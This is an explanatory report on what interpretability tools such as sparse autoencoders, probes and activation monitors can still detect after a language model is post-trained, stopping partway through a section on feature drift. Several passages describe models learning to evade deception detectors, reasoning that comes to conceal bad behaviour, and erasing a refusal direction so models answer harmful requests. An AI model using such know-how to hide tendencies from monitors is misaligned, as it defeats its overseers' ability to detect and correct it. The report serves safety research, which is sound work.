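# What Interpretability Tools Can Recover After a Language Model Has Been Post-Trained

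## Post-training and the tools that read a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, and most of its tools work on the numbers inside the network. Researchers usually apply them to language models that have finished training, including post-training, the late stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. If those stages have favoured some internal states over others, what can a tool applied afterwards still find?

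### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run it over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its computations) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they drive down is a loss, in this case the cross-entropy:

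$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. The true next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9.

This stage produces the base model, which continues text more readily than it answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

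*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training. Pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. The two phases are not cleanly separated, because late in base training the Olmo team mixed in instructions and worked reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. A "base model" may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

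Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict the assistant's side of example conversations. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special marker tokens, separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, though developers often compute it only on the assistant's tokens. The Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million such examples.

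Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or an automated method has marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and changes the language model's weights so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built pairs by taking the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. Lambert points out that preference training works on whole responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning works token by token, and that the model also gets examples of what to avoid.

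In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to a prompt and a program scores them. The Olmo 3 verifier for mathematics gives 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise; the one for code runs test cases. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, another language model awards a score between 0 and 1. Each response then gets an advantage, its reward minus the average reward of its group:

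$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the successful attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the success more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

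Reinforcement learning can pull a model a long way from where it started, so many recipes subtract a penalty from the reward. In simplified notation, the objective that Lambert gives is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities of the two have drifted apart. A larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. The Olmo 3 team left the penalty out.

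*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained an Olmo 2 model, used cross-entropy on assistant tokens, then DPO, then a reward from a verifier with a small penalty on drift. All of these losses are computed from text or from the probability the model gives to text. Training changes internal states, because the weight updates reach every layer, but no term in the loss specifies what an internal state should be. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities to the same text get the same score, even if their internal computations differ. A developer could add a term that penalises an internal state directly, but these recipes don't include one.

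The amount of this training has grown quickly. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek R1, the model that made this method popular, used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for pre-training. By 2026 a single experimental run could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. A result on a lightly post-trained model may not carry over to one that has been through far more reinforcement learning.

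### Activations and directions

A language model's internal states, called activations, are vectors, often with thousands of numbers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains for readers outside the field how the model computes them. Each of several dozen layers computes an activation for every token position in the prompt. Through a mechanism called attention, the activation at one position can draw on those at earlier positions but never on later ones. The model produces the next token from the activation at the last position after the final layer.

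Layers do not start afresh. A running vector at each position, the residual stream, passes up through the network, and each layer adds its own result to it:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + f_l(x^{(l)})$$

The function $f_l$ also depends on earlier positions, which the formula omits. Whatever an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it, so the stream is a convenient place to take readings. Because the network is a computer program, researchers can record, replace and restore any of its states.

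Reading an activation number by number, as if each entry (each neuron) stood for one thing, mostly does not work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once, where a feature is a property of the input or of the model's state. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons.

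The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons. If their average activations on texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), the arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. The first neuron can also contribute to other directions, which is how a few thousand neurons might represent far more than a few thousand features. Treating features as directions has been productive, but it is still an assumption, and Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods for decomposing a network lack solid theoretical foundations.

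Cosine similarity is the standard way to compare two directions:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. The cat vector above has a similarity of 1 with (1.6, 0, 0.7), which points the same way but is twice as long, and 0 with (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to it. Vectors that point in opposite directions score −1. Researchers use the measure, for instance, to check how closely the activations of a base model and its post-trained version match on the same token.

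### Sparse autoencoders

Averaging over cat texts works only for someone who already suspects that cats matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of directions without naming any in advance. It is a small separate network that researchers train to take an activation apart into a few pieces from a large learned dictionary and then put it back together. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common version called TopK. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $M$ units, with $M$ much larger than $d$, the encoder and its sparsity rule are

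$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each unit a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The units are called latents. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the survivors,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training lowers the reconstruction loss

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

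Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. Galichin and colleagues use 65,536 latents and keep 100 of them for any one activation.

A case small enough to do by hand has three neurons, four latents, $k = 2$ and both bias terms set to zero. Let the latents have the directions

- latent 1: (1, 0, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- latent 3: (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- latent 4: (−0.6, −0.8, 0)

and let the encoder use these same directions, so that a latent's score is its dot product with the activation. For $x$ = (2, 2.2, 2.1) the scores are 2, 3, 0.5 and −2.96. TopK keeps latents 1 and 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4), and the loss is 0² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25.

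The SAE dropped only latent 3, which had a real but small score. If that latent represented something a safety researcher was looking for, the SAE's output would not show it on this input, even though the information was in the activation.

Other SAEs, such as the one in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), encourage sparsity by adding a penalty on active latents to the loss. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the wrong level of sparsity produces incorrect features, so the choice of $\lambda$ matters.

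The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always returning the mean. If the mean were zero, the activation above would have a squared error of 0.25 and a squared distance from the mean of 13.25, giving an FVU of about 0.02. That score looks excellent even though the reconstruction lost latent 3. FVU averages over everything in the activation, so it can be low even when a weak but important feature is lost.

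People, or other models, label an SAE's latents by reading the texts on which each one is active, so a label is a hypothesis about what the latent means. Astral Codex Ten recounts how a latent that researchers had taken to mean "God" could turn out to fire on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no evident connection, and how different teams mapped the same model differently. Two relatives of the SAE raise the same problem: crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, and natural language autoencoders, which pass an activation through a written description.

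### Probes, monitors and steering

Sharkey and colleagues group interpretability methods by their starting point. With an SAE, researchers break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. With a probe, they first choose a concept and then test whether the activations encode it.

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

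$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for one class and near 0 for the other, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. They then test it on examples that it has not seen.

The common measure of success is AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. In pilot work, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI and to rate their confidence. GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34 depending on the prompt. This is well below 0.5, so the model was picking up a real difference between the messages but ranking them backwards.

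A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. In Laubrock's main experiments, on six base models and their post-trained versions, probes separated human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases in the texts also did well, so the probes may have recovered surface statistics that the models had passed along, rather than a judgement about authorship.

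A probe's failure is harder to interpret. If the probe does no better than chance, the information may be gone, but it may also be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The probe's training examples also limit what it can find, because researchers will not have thought of every context in which a concept can appear.

An activation monitor is a probe, or a similar detector, that runs while the model is being trained or used and flags certain states. Activation monitors are attractive because they are inexpensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which deals with misuse of Google's models, estimates that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the expense, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. It also found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones,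 so a monitor can fail when the inputs change, even if the model does not.

Steering is the test for influence. Researchers alter an activation while the model is running and watch what happens to its output. They can add a direction $r$, scaled by some amount $\alpha$, or (if $r$ has length 1) remove it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad x \leftarrow x - r(r^\top x)$$

Removing latent 2's direction from the toy activation turns (2, 2.2, 2.1) into (2, 0.4, −0.3) and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. In the best-known result of this kind, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction for refusal in chat models. Erasing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues build on this result.

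Steering can provide causal evidence that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot. It is weaker evidence of how the model uses that direction without steering, because a strong push can put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Steering can also promote the opposite of the expected behaviour, even along a direction that correctly identifies a concept, as in work by Torop and colleagues (2026) cited by Laubrock.

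## Why training could limit what an interpreter finds

The argument that post-training limits what a tool can find afterwards has five premises.

1. Post-training scores a model's text and not its internal states. This is established for the published recipes, though companies keep parts of their own recipes private.
2. Models with different internal computations can produce the same text. This is a mathematical fact, and the toy model below is enough to prove it.
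3. When post-training removes a behaviour, it changes how the model represents or uses whatever lay behind that behaviour. Something inside has to change if the outputs do, but what changes, and how much, is an empirical question.
4. A tool applied to the finished model can respond only to the weights and activations that the model has by then. This is true by definition, and researchers can get around it only with an earlier checkpoint.
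5. Some of the changes make the tool less likely to detect what researchers built it to find. This is empirical, and the argument stands or falls with it.

If all five hold, a tool that finds nothing in a post-trained model is less reassuring than its record on other models suggests. It is close to a tautology that tools show only what training left in place or left readable. The harder question is how much training removes or disguises, and whether this affects what safety researchers are looking for.

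### Four outcomes behind one change in behaviour

Suppose a base model readily insults people and its post-trained version never does. A user can see that the insults have stopped, but not which of several changes inside the model stopped them. In erasure, the activations no longer contain the information behind the behaviour, so no tool could recover it from them. In suppression, the model still represents the information, but the information no longer affects the output as it did. In re-encoding, the information remains in a form that an older tool does not read. In feature drift, an existing feature activates in different contexts or at a different strength, but no new feature has formed.

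Researchers can partly tell these apart using a probe trained on the base model (the old probe), a probe trained on the post-trained model (the new probe), and a steering test along the direction found in the base model.

| Outcome | Old probe | New probe | Steering along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | No better than chance | No better than chance, whatever the layer or type of probe | Removing the direction does nothing; adding it may still change the output |
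| Suppression | Works | Works | Has less effect than before, or none |
| Re-encoding | Fails | Works, if it can read the new form | Unreliable; researchers need the new direction |
| Feature drift | Works in part, but its threshold may be wrong | Works | Still has an effect, perhaps at another strength |

If a probe trained on the original model fails on the post-trained model, post-training may have erased the information or only changed how it is encoded. A study that uses only these older probes will therefore tend to exaggerate how much information post-training destroyed. A new probe trained on the post-trained model can also fail when the information is still there, and no finite number of failed probes proves that it was erased.

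Complete erasure may also be rare in a language model, because the prompt is still available. A powerful enough probe could recover the property from the prompt's words, much as Laubrock's word-counting classifiers did.

### A toy model

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two unrelated facts about an input. The first can be any number and averages zero. The second is 1 if some property is present and 0 if it is absent. The model stores them in an activation with three coordinates and outputs a weighted sum:

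$$h = (x_1, \; x_2, \; 0) \qquad\qquad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0h_3 = 2x_1 + 3x_2$$

Developers now train the model until $x_2$ no longer affects the output, which becomes $2x_1$. Training could do this by setting the output weight on the second coordinate to zero, by stopping the model from computing $x_2$, or by moving $x_2$ to the third coordinate, which the output ignores. The table shows these cases for one input, with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$. The old probe reports the property if the second coordinate is above 0.5.

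| Change | Activation | Output weights | Output | Old probe | New probe | Effect of adding 1 to coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | 11 | Works | Works | +3 |
| Output weight set to zero | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 8 | Works | Works | 0 |
| $x_2$ no longer computed | (4, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | 8 | Fails | Fails | +3 |
| $x_2$ moved to coordinate 3 | (4, 0, 1) | (2, 3, 0) | 8 | Fails | Works | +3 |

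All three trained models give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. When the output weight is zero, the activations are also identical to those before training. An SAE applied before and after training would therefore show no difference, even though the training had worked.

The steering column shows that adding 1 to the second coordinate still raises the output by 3 in the model that no longer computes $x_2$, because the output weight is intact. If adding an old direction restores the old behaviour, later parts of the network still respond to that direction, but this isn't evidence that the model still holds the information on ordinary inputs.

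Moving $x_2$ to the third coordinate combines re-encoding with suppression, since the output doesn't depend on that coordinate. In a case of pure feature drift, the second coordinate might instead hold $0.1x_2$. The output would then be 8.3, and a reading of 0.1 would fall below the old probe's threshold of 0.5. A monitor using that threshold could therefore stop flagging the feature, even though the probe's AUC would still be 1 because 0.1 ranks above 0.

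Which of these would training actually produce? Let $a$ be the strength with which the model writes $x_2$ to the second coordinate and $w$ the output weight there, so that the influence of $x_2$ is $aw$. If training adjusts only these two numbers, in small steps that lower the squared error, the steps are proportional to

$$\Delta a \propto -a w^2 \qquad\qquad \Delta w \propto -w a^2$$

and the quantity $w^2 - a^2$ stays constant throughout. The original model has $a = 1$ and $w = 3$, a difference of 8. Training takes $a$ to zero and leaves $w$ at about 2.8, which is erasure. A model with $a = 3$ and $w = 1$ has exactly the same outputs at the start, but there training takes $w$ to zero and leaves $a$ at about 2.8, which is suppression. The outcome depends on how the model happened to divide the work internally, and the loss has no say in it.

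Re-encoding needs some other cause. Even if training could also write $x_2$ to the third coordinate, the gradient for doing so would be zero, because the output ignores that coordinate. A penalty on a detector that reads the second coordinate could cause re-encoding, as could unrelated training that rearranges the activations. Real networks have many more routes than this one, and we cannot predict from the toy model which ones they use.

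### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a related point about networks in general. In its example, a small network learns to approximate $x^2$ with ten neurons. The output weights determine which single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. An SAE trained on the activations has no information about which direction that is, and will probably return a set of directions that does not include it.

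The essay distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the activations statistically, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. An SAE's latents can all look sensible and still not match the features the model uses. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately, and the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then only one latent has to be active at a time, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would require two.

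A base model has the same problem, but post-training makes it worse in one respect, because it can change which directions the later layers use without changing the activations. This happened in the toy model with the zeroed output weight.

Readers of the essay objected that steering can check whether the model uses a feature. The reply was that steering gives some signal but may not distinguish a true feature from a direction close to one. Another reader worked through the $x^2$ example and recovered the right direction from the gradients of the output with respect to the activations. This fits the essay's proposed remedy of using gradients, weights or several layers at once. The essay's title says "may be" because its argument is not conclusive, a point conceded in the comments.

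### What a silent detector is worth

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having some concealed tendency, before anyone looks inside. A detector fires in 90 per cent of models that have the tendency and, as a false alarm, in 5 per cent of models that do not. Researchers run it and it stays silent. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{tendency} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.010}{0.865} \approx 1.2\%$$

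Silence has cut the probability to about an eighth of what it was. Now suppose that training has selected for models in which the tendency is hard to read, and that the detector fires in only 20 per cent of true cases:

$$P(\text{tendency} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.080}{0.935} \approx 8.6\%$$

The researchers see the same negative result in both cases, but they learn almost nothing from it when the hit rate is reduced. A positive result remains more informative. If the detector fires, the probability of the tendency is about 67 per cent with the original hit rate and about 31 per cent with the reduced one, provided that the false-alarm rate has not changed. The argument about post-training is therefore mainly an argument against relying on negative findings.

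To use this calculation, researchers need to know the hit rate in the model they are studying. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes the same point about behavioural tests, where a 97 per cent pass rate means something very different if the test's sensitivity is 60 per cent than if it is 99 per cent. The hit rate is especially hard to measure for deception. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that validating a deception detector requires clear, labelled examples of models being honest and being strategically deceptive, and that obtaining them is the main obstacle. Researchers can plant a deceptive habit in a model and test the detector on it, but the hit rate might not be the same for a deceptive tendency that arose another way.

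There may also be no single thing inside the model to detect. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes intentional descriptions, which attribute beliefs and aims to a system ("the model is deceiving the user"), from algorithmic descriptions, which say how its computation works. In the simplest case, one variable in the algorithm corresponds to one intentional state, and the refusal direction comes close to this. But a state such as deception might be built up from simpler states, the network might implement it in several redundant ways, or it might have no compact counterpart in the algorithm. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but no single fact about the search algorithm contains that knowledge.

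A supervised probe can avoid part of this problem because it needs only labelled examples, not a theory of the mechanism. But someone still has to decide which examples count as deception, and that decision again relies on an intentional description.

Neel Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) reaches a similar view of negative findings without relying on selection. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is responding to an argument he once accepted, that developers need interpretability for reliable safeguards because a deceptive AI could fake its words much more easily than its internal states. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the hopeful case that looking inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Nanda objects that the tools miss things, that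 researchers have no ground truth to measure progress against, and that proving the absence of a deceptive mechanism seems extremely hard. It is unclear whether such a proof would require understanding 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent.

As a workaround, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. Nanda replied that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information nobody has noticed, for instance in the exact values of its latents, so researchers may understand less of the model than they think.

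Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and he wants it as one of several imperfect layers of defence. His view is milder than that of an earlier critique. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that most things people want from interpretability are probably easier to get without it. By December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described his team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods it could test on proxy tasks in current models.

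### Selection by gradients and selection by developers

The calculation above assumed that something had pushed the hit rate down. The most direct way to lower it is to include a detector's score in the training loss. Each update then pushes the weights toward a lower score, which may be easier to achieve by hiding the tendency than by losing it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that some models learned to evade a deception detector when trained against it in a realistic coding environment.

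Developers can also influence which models are selected without changing the loss. For example, they might use an interpretability result to decide whether to change the training data, switch methods, or release a different checkpoint. This pressure is much weaker because people make only a handful of such choices, while gradient descent makes an enormous number of small adjustments. This report later discusses what developers of production models have said about whether they make such choices.

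*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that using a detector to reject trained models differs in kind from training against it. For example, developers might have a list of training ideas of which only 10 per cent produce an aligned model, and a test that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass. If they train models from randomly chosen ideas and discard each one that fails, the first to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they instead penalise failure during training, and misaligned models can learn to pass with a small adjustment, the chance is probably still about 10 per cent.

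This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The post illustrates it with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

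This account makes selection by developers look harmless, but the 50 per cent figure assumes that each attempt is independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, disputes that assumption. The same people generate the ideas, and the runs share data and methods, so one failure is evidence about all the others.

The earlier detector shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, changing only the post-training data, and the concealed tendency comes from pre-training, so that either all ten have it or none does. The detector has its full 90 per cent hit rate, its errors are independent across variants, and the developer publishes a variant on which it was silent. If the tendency is present, the chance of at least one silent variant is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. If the tendency is absent, a silent variant is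 practically certain. An outsider who hears only that the published model passed should therefore put the probability at

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.65}{0.10 \times 0.65 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 6.7\%$$

rather than 1.2 per cent. No gradient ever touched the detector, and its hit rate on any one model is as good as it was. The result has lost its value as independent evidence because the developer used it to choose the model. Had the developer also reported that the other nine variants set off the alarm, nobody would take comfort from the tenth. A record of how many versions the developer tested, and what happened to the ones that failed, would restore much of what the selection took away.

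This does not mean that developers should never act on what they find. The reply sets out the trade-off in odds, with $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passed the test":

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Training on a test can make the test worse at telling aligned models from misaligned ones and still raise the odds that the model was aligned before it was tested. If training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better than by only discarding the models that fail, which leaves 50 per cent aligned. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise counts the ability to remove misalignment by iterating against detectors as a benefit of detection, and adds that this is more useful when the detectors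 are more robust.

### Objections and replies

One objection to this argument is that training on outputs doesn't directly penalise a model's internal states, so it's unclear why they would become harder to read. A commenter on Nanda's post goes further, arguing that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so the text may have been optimised far more than the activations, and in commercial models the activations could be the more faithful guide.

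The toy model supplies part of an answer. Nobody had penalised the activation there either, and the old probe still failed in two of the three trained models. Readability can disappear as a by-product. There is also evidence that pressure on outputs spreads, though it comes from written reasoning and not from activations. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes training against a monitor that saw only the final outputs. The models' step-by-step reasoning, which the monitor never saw, nevertheless came to conceal bad behaviour. The paper identifies two mechanisms:

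- A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too.
- Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

*Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes an earlier experiment in which a penalty for admitting to a certain form of cheating in the output also removed the admission from the reasoning. This spillover is easy to understand because the same model writes both texts in the same way. Activations are further removed from the output, so we can't assume that the penalty would affect them similarly. Researchers need to track probes through training to get direct evidence. In *The Probe Went Silent*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) interprets one result in *The Obfuscation Atlas* as a case of probes failing without any detector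 penalty.

Another objection is that fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so most of what pre-training built should survive. Nanda made a version of this argument in the comments under his post, replying to a worry about models that keep learning after release. He expected interpretability to break only if the tuning used a sizeable fraction of total training compute, assuming nobody optimised directly against the tools. He thought this would happen rarely enough that researchers could redo work such as training an SAE each time.

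This prediction is informal but reasonable, and it fits lightly trained models better than models that have had heavy reinforcement learning. Retraining an SAE also addresses only re-encoding and drift. It cannot recover information the model has lost, and without an earlier model for comparison, nobody would know what to look for in the new dictionary.

A small change in the weights does not always mean a small change in what a tool can read. The Alignment Forum post on validation is pessimistic about gradient training because it assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has a very close neighbour in weight space that passes. The reply argues that closeness alone does not determine where training goes, since the rest of the loss may favour one neighbour over the other. The size of the weight change is therefore little evidence of how much a tool's readings have changed, and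 researchers have to measure that change directly.

The strongest objection is that useful representations have to persist because the model's abilities depend on them. A model cannot refuse dangerous requests unless it can recognise them, so training it to refuse should preserve, and perhaps sharpen, its representation of danger. The same goes for most of what the model learns about people and the world in pre-training, since any capability that survives still requires the information behind it in some form.

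But "in some form" allows for re-encoding, and the guarantee covers only what the model still needs. In the toy model, $x_2$ had become irrelevant to the output, so training could discard it. A reader of the Apollo Research essay made the general point that a network can lose anything that does not help it with its task. That may include a habit that post-training has eliminated everywhere.

Post-training is also more likely to preserve the abilities that deception requires than a sign of deception itself. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests breaking strategic deception down into abilities that researchers could study separately, such as modelling the world, the user and oneself. A capable assistant needs all of these for honest work. A probe might find an accurate representation of what the user believes, but honest and deceptive models would both have one.

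## Applying a base model's sparse autoencoder to its fine-tuned version

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model amounts to a large set of probes, one for each latent. Researchers can apply all of them to the post-trained model at once without retraining. The reconstruction error roughly measures how much of the post-trained model's activations the SAE still captures.

### The first transfer experiments

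Kissane and colleagues, whose result Galichin and colleagues set out to explain, ran this test in 2024 on models that are small and old by today's standards. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, then applied each SAE to the other version of the same model. To test the swap, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. Mistral's chat version had a cross-entropy loss of 1.70 with its own activations and 10.37 with those activations set to zero. The base SAE's reconstruction gave nearly the same loss as the chat SAE's, although it used more active latents.

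There were two exceptions. The SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ by an unusual amount. In all the models, the SAEs also failed on a few activations with very large norms (lengths), which Kissane and colleagues had to exclude from most of their measurements. These activations came from under 1 per cent of tokens, mostly newlines and the marker that opens a text. The failures may still matter to a safety researcher who is studying a single position in a prompt. Galichin and colleagues, for example, take their refusal readings from the last token before the model's reply, which in Gemma's chat template is a newline.

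Kissane and colleagues updated Mistral's base SAE by training it on another 5 million tokens of chat activations. It then performed about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and they didn't need to exclude the outliers. This supports Nanda's expectation that researchers could update their tools after each round of tuning. The comparison covered only reconstruction and sparsity, so it's unclear whether the updated SAE's latents were as easy to interpret as the chat SAE's.

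A smaller course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, studied more specialised fine-tunes of Mistral-7B on mathematics and Gemma 2B on Python code.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity of activations, base against fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained in the base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
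| Variance explained in the fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Loss added by the reconstruction, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss added by the reconstruction, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations before and after | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions. On the Python model, a variance explained of −10.27 means that the squared error was about eleven times the variance, so predicting the mean every time would have been far more accurate. But the coding data may not be the cause, because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, for which transfer had already failed. The project also tested both models on the text used to train the SAEs, which did not focus on code or mathematics.

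On the base Gemma model, 48 per cent of the SAE's latents never fired across 256,000 tokens, whereas on the Python model, where the SAE failed, almost all of them fired at least occasionally. Anyone relying on the old labels would have seen many detections and had no reason to trust them. A failure this large is easy to catch because it shows up in the reconstruction error.

### Feature drift

Kissane and colleagues thought their SAEs transferred because base and chat activations are so similar, but Galichin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. They studied six base models and their chat versions from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They looked at three layers in each model, at roughly 35, 55 and 75 per cent of its depth. They trained the base SAEs on 2 billion tokens of general pre-training text.

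To test transfer, Galichin and colleagues ran the base model on pre-training text, then the base model on chat text, and finally the chat model on chat text. Changing the text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5 per cent, and changing the model added another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the deterioration therefore came from unfamiliar text and would have occurred without fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no deterioration, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

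It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. Starting from a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.20, a total rise of 8 percentage points would give 0.28, while a relative rise of 8 per cent would give about 0.22.

SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the base SAEs, even though they were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many, because computing resources were limited. With equal training, the gap might well have been wider. The chat SAEs were also trained on chat text, so part of their advantage comes from the data.

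Galichin and colleagues then compared the base and chat models' activations on identical tokens. The cosine similarity was below 0.9 on 13.0 per cent of tokens in early layers, 17.1 per cent in middle layers and 12.7 per cent in late layers (medians across the models). So similarity can account for most tokens, but the base SAE also seemed to cope with the rest. On those divergent tokens they computed two ratios. The first, the explained ratio, is

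$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}}, x_{\text{base}})}$$

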